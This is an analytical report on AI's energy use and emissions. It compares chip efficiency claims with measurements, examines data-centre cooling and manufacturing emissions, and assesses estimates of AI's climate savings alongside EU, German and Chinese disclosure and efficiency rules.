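Manufacturers usually quote a chip's energy efficiency as peak speed per watt of rated power, and Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) bases its trend on such figures. Peak figures depend heavily on the number format. The peak performance per watt of Google's training systems rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025, but that compares 16-bit arithmetic on the oldest chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the newest. With 16-bit arithmetic on both, the rise is about 15-fold, or 40% a year, the same rate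 as Epoch AI's trend.

The next table compares peak gains with measured gains. The TPU measurements, from Huang and Patterson's *AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026), cover Google's whole fleet, including servers and cooling. The Nvidia measurements, from Chung and colleagues, cover only the GPUs.

| Newer chip against older | Gain in peak performance per watt | Measured gain in work per unit of energy |
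|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p against v4 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| Ironwood against TPU v5p | 2.8× (16-bit), 5.6× (8-bit) | 3.7× |
| B200 against H100, language models | 1.6× (16-bit) | 1.5× |
| B200 against H100, images | 1.6× (16-bit) | 1.2× |
| B200 against H100, video | 1.6× (16-bit) | 1.04× |

Ironwood's measured gain falls between its two peak figures, probably because only some of its work uses 8-bit numbers. The figures for Nvidia's chips are medians of widely varying results. When both chips had to answer equally fast, the B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons on language models, but the results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. A small model can leave much of a B200 idle, and the idle part still draws power.

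Nvidia advertises far larger gains. Its page on the B200's embodied carbon gives "up to 15x" for inference, and Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives up to 25 times for the GB300 system over the H100's generation. Nvidia promises that its Vera Rubin system will deliver ten times the performance per watt of its predecessor, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*.

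A gain that large is possible on a job that the old chip is poorly suited to. In *The 1/W Law*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled how a 405-billion-parameter model would run on eight H100s, where the parameters left enough memory for only one request at a time. Eight of the newer B200s had room for 17, and output per watt rose 24-fold. For a 70-billion-parameter model serving a realistic mix of requests, the gain was about 1.7-fold. An accurate "up to" figure can therefore still greatly overstate what a whole data centre would save.

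Peak arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend more on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

Emissions also depend on how fully operators use their chips. Schneider and colleagues report that an idle machine draws about 60% of its average power. Huang and Patterson report that emissions per operation on the older TPU v5e fell by 43% in 15 months, which they attribute to a 72% rise in average use. Some of the fall may instead come from Google's clean-power contracts, because the later measurement used newer figures for the carbon intensity of its electricity.

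Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that servers running AI models for users will average only 20% of their full computing capacity in 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. This assumption comes from industry experts, and there is little measured data to check it against. If average use and idle power were both 30% instead of 20%, all US data centres together would use about a fifth more electricity in 2030.

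For a fixed task, the progress is still very large. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and emitted an estimated 552 tonnes. On Ironwood, the electricity for that many operations would emit about 61 tonnes at the average carbon intensity of the grids Google uses. Jouppi and colleagues do a similar calculation for TPU v5p, with credit for clean-power contracts, but print the answer as 83 million tonnes when it should be 83 tonnes.

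### Cooling

Smith and colleagues estimate that US sites housing AI equipment have an average PUE of 1.145, and they expect 1.136 in 2030. Eliminating all the overhead from cooling and power delivery at a PUE of 1.145 would save only about 13% of a site's electricity, the same as about five months of chip efficiency gains at 40% a year. The average PUE for all US data centres was 1.45 in 2024, so moving work out of older buildings can save considerably more.

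Most new AI servers need liquid cooling because air cannot carry the heat away fast enough. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and takes the heat out of the building. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A server rack will then give off as much heat as 30 household gas boilers. Packing chips this tightly shortens the links between them, which saves energy that PUE doesn't measure.

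PUE can get worse when liquid cooling saves energy. Suppose a site's computers use 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for the fans inside the servers, and its overheads use 150 kW, giving a PUE of 1.15. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and the overheads stay the same, total use falls from 1,150 to 1,100 kW, but the PUE rises to 1.16 because the fans counted as computing equipment.

Waste heat from data centres can replace fuel used to heat nearby buildings. In Odense, Denmark, heat pumps raise the temperature of the heat from a Meta data centre and feed it into the city's district heating network. Meta expected the scheme to supply up to 100,000 MWh a year, enough for about 6,900 homes. If that heat replaced gas boilers emitting 220 g per kWh of heat, it would avoid 22,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Running the heat pumps would add back about 4,000 tonnes, assuming they delivered four units of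 heat per unit of electricity and the electricity had the EU's average carbon intensity.

According to Borenstein and McDermott, the IEA estimates that data centres could heat about 10% of European homes by 2030, but only if district heating networks used all of the heat. Many sites are far from these networks, and homes need little heat in summer. Liquid cooling helps because it supplies steady heat at a more useful temperature than air cooling. But reusing heat doesn't reduce the data centre's own electricity use, and it cuts emissions less if the network already runs on clean heat.

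### Emissions from making chips

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps in a clean room, and the machines and air filters run day and night. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, attributes about half of its emissions to the energy it buys, according to Schneider and colleagues. Factories also use fluorinated gases to etch circuits and clean equipment, some of which warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide if they escape treatment.

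Memory accounts for an average of about 38% of manufacturing emissions across the five TPUs that Schneider and colleagues studied. Manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled from TPU v5e to its successor, v6e, mainly because Google tripled the memory in the server that controls the chips.

| Product | Embodied emissions per chip (kg CO2e) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 402 | Chip and its share of the server and building |
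| TPU v6e | 692 | Same |
| TPU v5p | 1,101 | Same |
| H100, Nvidia's estimate | 164 | Card and its share of the board |
| H100, independent estimate | 225 | Card |

*The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) provides the independent estimate. It attributes 176 kg to memory, compared with Nvidia's 68 kg. This is probably too high because it is based on how much memory chips stored per square centimetre in 2015 to 2021, and newer chips store more. The paper's figure for the processor, 16 kg compared with Nvidia's 42 kg, is probably too low because it leaves out the extra emissions from making finer circuits.

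Morand and colleagues estimate that the footprint of a typical Nvidia workstation card rose from about 50 kg in 2013 to about 200 kg for recent models. Making the AI cards that Nvidia sold in the year to September 2024 emitted about 0.7 million tonnes (range 0.4 to 1.1 million). This is about 1% of the 65 million tonnes that electricity for AI-focused data centres may have caused in 2025. The 0.7 million figure excludes servers, buildings and other companies' chips, and Nvidia's sales have grown since then.

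Manufacturing emissions per operation are falling, even though making each chip emits more. Nvidia reports a 24% drop per operation from the H100 to the B200. The B200 does 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so making one must emit about 1.7 times as much if both chips last equally long. Nvidia's figure for the B200 is 0.5 grams per 10<sup>18</sup> operations, while Google's for TPU v5p is 58. The difference is weak evidence about which chip is cleaner to make, because Google also counts the server and building and divides by the operations its chips actually performed.

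When a chip runs on very clean electricity, making it can cause more emissions than powering it. Schneider and colleagues calculate that if clean power covered 90% of Google's electricity use, hour by hour, a TPU v6e's electricity would cause about 509 kg of emissions over six years, less than its embodied emissions of 692 kg.

### When does a new chip repay its manufacture?

If Google replaces TPU v5e chips with v6e chips in an existing building, each new chip adds 583 kg of embodied emissions, excluding the building. The emissions from making the old chips have already happened, so they don't affect the comparison.

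In Google's fleet, TPU v5e chips used 2.16 kWh per 10<sup>18</sup> operations and v6e chips used 0.86 kWh, a saving of 1.30 kWh. The published figures imply that one v6e performs about 3,000 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year, nearly as many as five v5e chips. Each v6e therefore saves about 3,000 × 1.30 = 3,900 kWh a year compared with doing the same work on v5e chips.

**Months to repay = 12 × embodied emissions ÷ (energy saved per year × carbon intensity)**

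| Electricity supply | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions saved per year (kg) | Months to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-carbon grid | 50 | 195 | 36 |
| European Union average | 170 | 660 | 11 |
| World average | 435 | 1,700 | 4 |
| India average (mostly coal) | 695 | 2,700 | 3 |

On a grid that emits less than about 25 g/kWh, the new chip would not save enough to offset the emissions from its manufacture within the six-year life that Google assumes. Smith and colleagues assume an average life of five years and cite experts who say that some AI chips last only one to three. If the new chip lasted only one year, replacing the old one on the 50 g/kWh grid would raise emissions.

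The saving also shrinks if the old chips become more efficient through fuller use, as Google's v5e did. If the new chip saved half as much energy, it would take six years on the low-carbon grid, and about five months in India, to offset the emissions from making it. Cleaner factories would shorten that time. Schneider and colleagues calculate that 90% clean power at the factories could cut manufacturing emissions by 47%, if half of those emissions come from electricity.

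Replacing chips early is better for the climate on a coal-heavy grid, but keeping working chips longer is usually better on a very clean one. Replacement only helps if the old chips stop running. A company that is short of computing power will probably keep them on, in which case the new chips add both manufacturing emissions and electricity use.

### Optical, analogue and brain-inspired chips

Optical processors use light to do the multiplications. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues ran the language model BERT and an image classifier on an optical processor with nearly the accuracy of an electronic chip. The processor performed 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with a peak of up to 1.4 trillion per watt for the H100. Optical processors use energy to convert signals between light and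 electricity and to store numbers, which they still do electronically.

Light is already useful for connecting chips. Google has used optical switches since TPU v4, and tiny mirrors in these switches redirect light between racks. Jouppi and colleagues explain that the switches can route around a broken machine, so thousands of working chips don't have to sit idle.

Analogue in-memory chips store a model's parameters as electrical properties of the memory and do the arithmetic there, which avoids most of the data movement. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (2023) describes an IBM chip that reached up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt, about nine times the H100's peak efficiency. But the arithmetic is less precise, and the speech model needed five chips for only 45 million parameters. At that density, a 70-billion-parameter model would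 need nearly 8,000 chips.

Brain-inspired chips save energy by activating circuits only when a signal arrives. In 2025, Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. The adapted model used about half as much energy as a conventional model on a small GPU made for portable devices. That is promising for phones and robots, but a data centre GPU that handles hundreds of requests together is much harder to beat on energy efficiency.

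Reversible computing would recover energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat each time they switch. The start-up Vaire Computing has demonstrated this recovery in small test circuits, but they are far from able to run a useful AI model. Reversible circuits tend to run slowly, so doing the same work in the same time would need more silicon and cause more manufacturing emissions.

The analogue result is the strongest evidence that a different kind of chip could save a lot of energy. But the largest model in these demonstrations was less than a hundredth the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, and a forecast for 2030 should not count on any of these chips.

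### Why physical limits are a poor guide

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. At its peak efficiency, an H100 uses about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, over 200 million times as much. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the H100 would still use over 200,000 times the minimum.

This gap leaves room for improvement, but computing close to the minimum would be extremely slow, and the minimum leaves out the energy needed to send signals along wires, keep memory powered and prevent errors. The size of the gap also doesn't predict how fast chips will improve. For decades, transistors' power use fell in proportion to their size. That stopped in the mid-2000s, when chips were even further from the limit than they are now. More recently, TPU v5p was only about 1.1 times as efficient as v4, while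 Ironwood, released just two years after v5p, was 3.7 times as efficient as v5p.

Some sources of progress will also run out long before that limit. Chips have gone from using 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, 8-bit and, for some work, 4-bit numbers, but few halvings remain, and models lose accuracy when numbers have very few bits.

The past trend, a 40% gain in energy efficiency a year, is a better basis for a forecast, though the pace varies greatly between chip generations. If all chips in use had improved at that rate, the past year's 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity would still have needed about 85% more power.

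## Does AI save more emissions than it causes?

Nobody has measured whether AI saves more emissions than it causes. According to modelled estimates, AI could save roughly three to fifteen times as much as data centres emit in 2035, but only if people use it widely. These estimates don't subtract the emissions that AI's applications add. Most of the possible savings would come from specialised programs that need little computing, so the savings are a weak argument for building so many data centres.

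### The estimate by Stern and colleagues

Stern and colleagues reached their total of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by adding up their estimates for three sectors that together cause roughly half of the world's emissions.

| Sector | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving (billion tonnes CO2e a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wind and solar plants generate up to 20% more from the same capacity | 1.8 |
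| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins' market share rises from 8–14% to 18–33%, or to 27–50% in the highest case | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More people share vehicles, and adoption of electric vehicles is 25 to 28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

To estimate adoption, the researchers rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each product would be in 2035, with and without AI. They converted the ratings into market shares using curves based on how quickly similar products spread in the past. The results therefore depend on judgements about what AI will achieve. In the highest case for food, AI improves the taste and texture of alternative proteins and makes them as cheap as the meat and dairy they replace. Food accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes at the top of the range, so that figure depends largely on a forecast of what people will eat.

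The figure for power also looks optimistic. AI would help mainly by improving grid management, so that less wind and solar power goes to waste. For output to rise by 20% that way alone, a grid would have to be wasting at least a sixth of its wind and solar power beforehand.

Stern and colleagues cautiously assumed that data centres will emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, while the IEA's central projection is only 0.35 billion. If the IEA is right, AI would offset data centres' emissions even if it achieved only a ninth of the lowest estimated saving. But Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects and any help that AI gives to high-emitting activities. The data behind their estimate are not public, so outsiders can't easily test how much the total depends on each rating.

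### What the 36% means

Stern and colleagues estimate that AI would close 36% of the gap between the three sectors' expected emissions in 2035 and an ambitious emissions pathway. This is a share of the gap, not a 36% cut in the sectors' total emissions. The midpoint of their range, a reduction of 4.3 billion tonnes, implies a gap of about 12 billion tonnes.

Joshi mistakenly describes the 36% as a reduction in global emissions, which would be a cut several times as large. AI Magazine's *How AI Could Slash Nearly Half of Global Emissions* makes a bigger mistake, because "nearly half" is the three sectors' share of emissions, not the amount AI would save. Trellis' *Study* (2025) puts the upper estimate at around 10% of current global emissions, which is about right. The lower estimate is about 6%, so Al Gore's range of 6% to 9% was close, although he gave the wrong date.

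All of these savings are measured against a forecast of emissions on the current trajectory, as Scientific American notes, so AI could save billions of tonnes while total emissions stayed level or rose.

### The IEA's estimates

The IEA made its own estimate in *Energy and AI* (2025), using an approach it called exploratory. The report's chapter *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications would cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), and three to four times what the IEA expected data centres to emit.

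This is well below the estimate by Stern and colleagues, and food explains only part of the difference. Without meat and dairy, their total for power and light vehicles is still 2.3 to 2.4 billion tonnes, compared with the IEA's 1.4 billion for energy use in general.

The IEA did not predict that the savings would happen. It saw no momentum towards adopting AI widely enough to achieve them, and warned that rebound effects could cancel out the benefit. IEA staff wrote in RiEnergia that AI-focused companies had received only 2% of the money raised by energy start-ups, and that even the full savings would be much smaller than the cuts needed to meet climate goals.

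In 2026 the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* estimated savings in energy instead of emissions. It found that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules (EJ) by 2035, including 8 EJ in industry. For example, programs that analyse sensor readings can keep a steelworks closer to its most efficient settings, and cameras can catch faulty products before more material goes to waste. Such tools could cut energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3% to 10%.

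The main obstacles are staffing, equipment and access to data rather than computing power. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest problem was a lack of staff with digital skills. Much of their equipment isn't connected to any network, and policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity use. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* contrasts this slow progress with the rapid growth of AI-focused data centres.

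### Google's 41 million tonnes

Google's claim is closer to a measurement, because it concerns products that people used in 2025. Brandt writes that nine of them helped others cut emissions by an estimated 41 million tonnes that year. The nine include Nest thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, a traffic-light project called Green Light, and Waymo's driverless taxis. That estimate excludes the 58 million tonnes that Google says it avoided in its own operations and supply chain.

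The 41 million tonnes of claimed savings are 1.3 times Alphabet's total emissions of 31.2 million tonnes, a count that uses local grid averages. Brandt calls the savings roughly three times Google's own emissions, which is true using the company's ambition-based count of about 14.5 million tonnes.

Whether the 41 million tonnes are real depends on what would have happened without the products. For 2024, Google credited its Solar API, which uses AI to map the solar potential of rooftops, with helping partners cut emissions by 6 million tonnes. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the entire saving from rooftop panels installed with the tool's help. Many homeowners would presumably have bought panels anyway. If 5% of the installations would not have happened without the tool, it saved 300,000 tonnes.

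A credible claim also needs evidence that people acted on what the AI told them, and an allowance for rebound. Suppose a map app suggests routes that would save 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide on each of a billion trips, or 200,000 tonnes in total:

- If drivers follow the suggestion on 60% of trips, the saving is 120,000 tonnes.
- If half of those drivers would have taken the same route without the app, it falls to 60,000.
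- If easier journeys lead to extra driving that cancels a fifth of the remainder, it falls to 48,000.

The last adjustment, for rebound effects, could be much larger for driverless taxis. The IEA gives the example of people switching from public transport to autonomous cars, which could undercut AI's benefits.

Adding up several companies' claims risks double counting. Google, the panel manufacturer, the installer and the homeowner could each report the saving from one rooftop. Each might have helped, but the emissions are cut only once. Google's total also covers only products that cut emissions. A full account would subtract the emissions from products that lead people to drive, fly or buy more.

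An older Google claim had much weaker support. The company said for years that AI could cut global emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030, and repeated this in an April 2025 policy paper for the European Union. Joshi traced the figure to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had extrapolated it from its experience with clients.

### Which kind of AI saves emissions?

Joshi's 2026 review covers 154 claims from eight prominent sources, including the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications from Google and Microsoft. Joshi sorted the claims by the evidence they cited and the kind of AI involved. Only four concerned general-purpose generative tools such as chatbots, all from a 2023 Microsoft document. One was that the company's coding assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which doesn't cut emissions by itself.

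The other 150 claims concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as programs that forecast wind power or recognise objects in satellite images. This group also includes generative models built for a narrow purpose, such as proposing new chemical structures. Some of the citations were very poor. To support a claimed 5% fuel saving on cruise ships, the IEA cited a website that named no human authors.

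The review has its own limits. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft, and Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) states that environmental organisations commissioned and published the review. Joshi did not examine the models behind the IEA's total or Stern's, and acknowledges that some examples include measured reductions. The conclusion that a net benefit "lacks any credible basis" is therefore too strong. The review is much better evidence that companies rarely document their savings and that few of those savings come from chatbots.

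That second finding matters because chatbots and other generative models use most of the energy. Joshi cites scenarios from the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, a co-founder of the non-profit Climate Change AI, concludes that "we can have the former without the latter", meaning the helpful AI without the energy-hungry kind.

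Generative AI and the AI used to save energy are not completely separate. They often run on the same chips, and revenue from chatbots helps pay for better chips. General-purpose models may also ease the shortage of digital skills, for example by letting a factory engineer set up energy-saving software without hiring a specialist. Nobody has estimated how much this would save, but it is probably the best argument for crediting generative AI with some of the savings.

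### Oil and gas

AI also helps companies produce fossil fuels. The foreword to *Energy and AI* says energy companies already use AI for exploration and production, among other tasks. Joshi's review mentions that AI helps them extract more, but gives no tonnage.

If AI made oil cheap enough to raise consumption by 1%, carbon dioxide emissions would rise by about 157 million tonnes a year, nearly as much as all data centres emitted in 2025. This estimate is based on the world using roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, each of which emits about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide when burned.

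However, an extra barrel from one field raises world consumption by less than a barrel, because it lowers the price slightly and other producers respond by pumping less. If they cut back by 80 barrels for every 100 that AI adds, only 20 of those barrels increase emissions. AI can also reduce the industry's emissions by detecting methane leaks. The total effect could be large, but there is too little evidence to estimate it.

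### Economic growth

AI could raise emissions by making people richer, because they would buy more goods, travel more and heat larger homes. The IEA estimates that AI-driven economic growth would make global energy demand 1% to 4% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The analysis draws on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD took results from experiments on how much faster people work with AI, applied them to each country's mix of industries, then traced the effects through trade.

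Forecasts of economic growth from AI vary widely. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* lists estimates of about 1% to 7% in total extra output over ten years, and one scenario in which artificial general intelligence leads to growth of 18% a year. At 18% growth, the IEA's range for energy demand would be far too low unless clean power grew just as fast.

The IEA's figures allow a rough estimate of the net effect. If energy emissions are 30 billion tonnes in 2035, close to what its 2025 figures imply, and each percentage point of energy demand adds or saves 300 million tonnes, the result is:

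| Effect in 2035 | Million tonnes of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Savings from AI applications, if barriers fall | −900 |
| Emissions from data centres | +350 |
| Emissions from extra economic growth | +300 to +1,200 |
| Net effect | −250 to +650 |

AI could therefore reduce or increase emissions even if every energy saving in the IEA's estimate came true. The estimate probably overstates the emissions from growth, because the IEA expects most of the growth in rich countries and in services, which use relatively little energy. It also leaves out oil and gas extraction, which could add emissions, and new technologies and changes in diet, which could reduce them.

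A company that claims credit for all the emissions AI saves should also count the emissions from what AI helps people produce. Economic growth from AI also has benefits that an emissions total doesn't include, and few people would want to keep incomes down to save energy. According to the IEA, energy policy and technology will affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

### Would fewer data centres mean smaller savings?

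In the estimates by Stern and colleagues and the IEA, building more data centres adds emissions but does not increase the savings. Stern and colleagues calculated data centre emissions for slow, medium and fast growth in AI, but based the savings on what they expected AI to do for power, food and transport. The IEA compared a single savings figure with both its central and its fastest-growing projections for data centres.

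A useful tool can need very little computing. Running Google's Solar API, for example, emitted about 1,000 tonnes in 2024. Even if it led to only 5% of the solar panels, it would have saved 300 times as much as it emitted. Alphabet's total emissions the following year were about 31,000 times those of the tool, so tools like this could account for only a tiny part of the company's electricity use.

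The savings could depend on more computing if larger models helped find better batteries or proteins that smaller ones would have missed. But a discovery made in 2030 would have little time to cut emissions by 2035. The more immediate problem is getting factories, grid operators and building owners to use existing software. Stern told LSE that the commercial incentives to do this may be weak without active public policy.

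Companies could find out much more about what their products save. For example, Google could offer fuel-efficient routes to a random half of Google Maps drivers for a month, then compare the two groups' fuel use and distance driven. The comparison would show how many drivers followed the suggestions, how many would have chosen those routes anyway, and whether the suggestions led them to drive more.

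## Would disclosure rules and efficiency standards reduce emissions?

Disclosure rules and efficiency standards would probably cut data centres' emissions by less than a tenth, while the IEA expects those emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but many data centres have not filed the required reports, and the EU keeps the data on individual sites confidential. Current and planned efficiency standards mostly limit the energy used for cooling and other overheads, which is already low in AI data centres.

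| Rule | Who must do what | From when | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models record their energy use | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU data centre reporting | Sites of 500 kW or more report their energy and water use | September 2024, then every May | National authorities and the Commission | Left to each country |
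| EU rating scheme | The same sites get a public label | August 2027 | National authorities, with no outside audit | None in the March 2026 draft |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | Sites of 300 kW or more meet PUE limits, and new ones reuse heat | July 2026 to July 2030 | A federal agency | Fines of up to €100,000 |
| China's 2024 action plan | New large sites keep PUE at 1.25 or below | End of 2025 | Authorities that approve projects | Refusal of approval |
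| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue report their emissions | August 2026 | The state's air regulator, with outside assurance | Up to $500,000 a year |
| Antalya AI pledge | Signatories choose their own actions | November 2026 | Signatories, at yearly climate conferences | None |

### What AI developers must record

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to document the energy consumption of each general-purpose model. Developers that don't know the figure may estimate it from the computing they used. The AI Office can ask for the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it, so the public would still have to guess how much energy a model like GPT-4 took to train.

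The Act also doesn't specify which computing to include, so a developer could count only the final training run and leave out most of the energy used to develop the model. Open models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the Act.

Hugging Face, Salesforce and other partners launched AI Energy Score, a voluntary public label, in February 2025. They run models through the same set of tasks on the same type of GPU, measure the GPU's energy use and award one to five stars. Developers of closed models can run the test themselves and submit the results, but they have little reason to submit a model that would score badly.

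The stars can help a company choose between two open models of similar quality. But they don't measure accuracy, and the most efficient model may get most answers wrong, as happened in the routing test by Siddiqui and colleagues. A laboratory test also can't reproduce the large batches that make commercial services more efficient.

### The first European data centre reports

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report on their performance. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report the previous year's energy use, water use, waste heat reuse and renewable energy for each site by 15 May. They don't have to report how much of the computing is AI.

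The first reports were due in September 2024. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report by consultants, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites had reported. Six countries supplied no usable data.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Data centres that reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
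| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 35% is a share of an estimated total that includes sites too small to have to report, so it doesn't measure compliance. Nobody can calculate the compliance rate, because no government could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory. A government will struggle to penalise sites for failing to report if it doesn't know which ones have to. The Green Web Foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, wrote in *What we've learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe* that it knew of no consequences for failing to report.

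Some operators lacked the data. More than half of the reporting sites were colocation data centres, which rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers, so the operators may not know how those servers perform. In Ireland, the problem was that the government had trouble setting up a system to collect the reports.

Many of the numbers also look wrong. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed computing equipment, but its computers used only 15.5 GWh in the year, an average of about 1,760 kW, which would mean they ran at a tenth of their capacity. The medians, 1,287 kW and 5.4 GWh, imply a much more plausible 48%. A few very large errors, such as entering watts instead of kilowatts, could explain the difference. The consultants suspected a similar unit error in the renewable power figures.

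The next round had many of the same problems. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) found that 104 Dutch data centres had reported, up from 80 a year earlier, but outside estimates of the Dutch total ranged from 184 to 289. The 27% of reporting sites that left out their energy use had 48% of the reported floor space. The institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) concluded that worries about confidentiality had compromised the round.

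Even incomplete data can correct a mistaken belief. In the first reports, the average PUE of Europe's smallest data centres was only about 40% higher than that of the largest, according to the Green Web Foundation. Large cloud companies had argued that the small sites were extremely wasteful, with PUEs well above 2 or 3. The real gap could be larger than reported, because the most wasteful small sites may not have submitted data.

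### Trade secrets and the A-to-G label

Operators often object that their energy data are trade secrets. A site's electricity use shows roughly how much computing capacity it has, and competitors could infer from a rising figure that a company is expanding. The directive lets operators withhold trade secrets from the public, and the 2024 regulation treats all data on individual sites as confidential. Governments and the Commission can see the site data, but the public gets only national and EU totals.

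The objection has some merit for a company planning an expansion. It is weaker for a large site that is already running, because competitors can learn a lot about it from commercial lists and satellite images, which Guidi and colleagues used for their US study. Reports on the previous calendar year also reveal little about current plans.

The rating scheme would make some of the data public. The Commission adopted it on 21 September 2026, and the European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes a label like those on fridges. The EU's database would generate the label automatically from each site's report, starting by 15 August 2027.

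Each site would get one grade for PUE and another for water use. The label would also show where the site's energy comes from, whether it helps to pay for new clean power plants, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and whether it is ready to supply waste heat. Linklaters doesn't list total electricity use or emissions among the label's contents, so the label could show how efficiently a building is cooled without showing how much it pollutes.

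The grades for PUE come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026):

| Grade | PUE |
|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less |
| B | Above 1.15, up to 1.25 |
| C | Above 1.25, up to 1.35 |
| D | Above 1.35, up to 1.5 |
| E | Above 1.5, up to 1.7 |
| F | Above 1.7, up to 1.9 |
| G | Above 1.9 |

The average US site with AI equipment, at 1.145, would already get an A. The scale can distinguish a modern data centre from an old server room, but it will do little to distinguish between new AI data centres.

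The label's information on energy sources could mislead buyers more than its PUE grade. In the first reports, renewables covered more than 85% of the electricity at sites of every size, but about 70% of these claims relied on certificates and only 0.2% on generation at the site. The July draft made the basic certificate measure easier to meet, because renewable power no longer has to come from the data centre's electricity market zone or be generated when the data centre uses electricity. The label would separately show a stricter measure that requires new plants and generation at the time of use.

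The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) would also let operators of data centres under construction volunteer for a label, by reporting the performance they expect after two years of operation. A developer could then show investors or a planning authority a good grade before the site opened. The operator would have to report real data every year after opening, but the planning authority would already have made its decision.

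Peters of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026) that the scheme ignores differences between sites. A data centre in Spain needs more cooling than an identical one in Finland, so it will tend to get a worse grade. The March draft would address this by attaching a document that explains local conditions, but buyers may look only at the letter grade.

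### PUE limits in Germany and China

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires reports and also limits PUE. Data centres that opened before July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. Newer ones must reach 1.2 within two years of opening, so none has to meet that limit before July 2028. The Commission's technical report gives the limit for new sites as 1.3, but it cites a draft of the law.

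New German sites must also reuse 10% of their energy as heat if they open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. The law makes exceptions, for example where no nearby heat network will take the heat. A site that used 100 GWh a year and reused 10% of it would avoid about 2,200 tonnes of emissions if the heat replaced gas boilers, before counting emissions from any heat pumps. Generating the site's electricity would emit 17,000 tonnes at the EU's average carbon intensity.

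The maximum fine of €100,000 is small for a large operator. It would be 1% of that site's annual electricity bill at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The limits may not last, because the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to cut the Act back to what EU law requires, and EU law doesn't yet limit PUE.

China's 2024 action plan aimed to bring the average PUE of its data centres below 1.5 by the end of 2025. New large sites were to reach 1.25, or 1.2 in regions designated as national computing hubs. Officials can enforce these limits by refusing to approve a project, and Beijing's city government charges inefficient data centres more for electricity. Either measure could cost a developer far more than Germany's fine.

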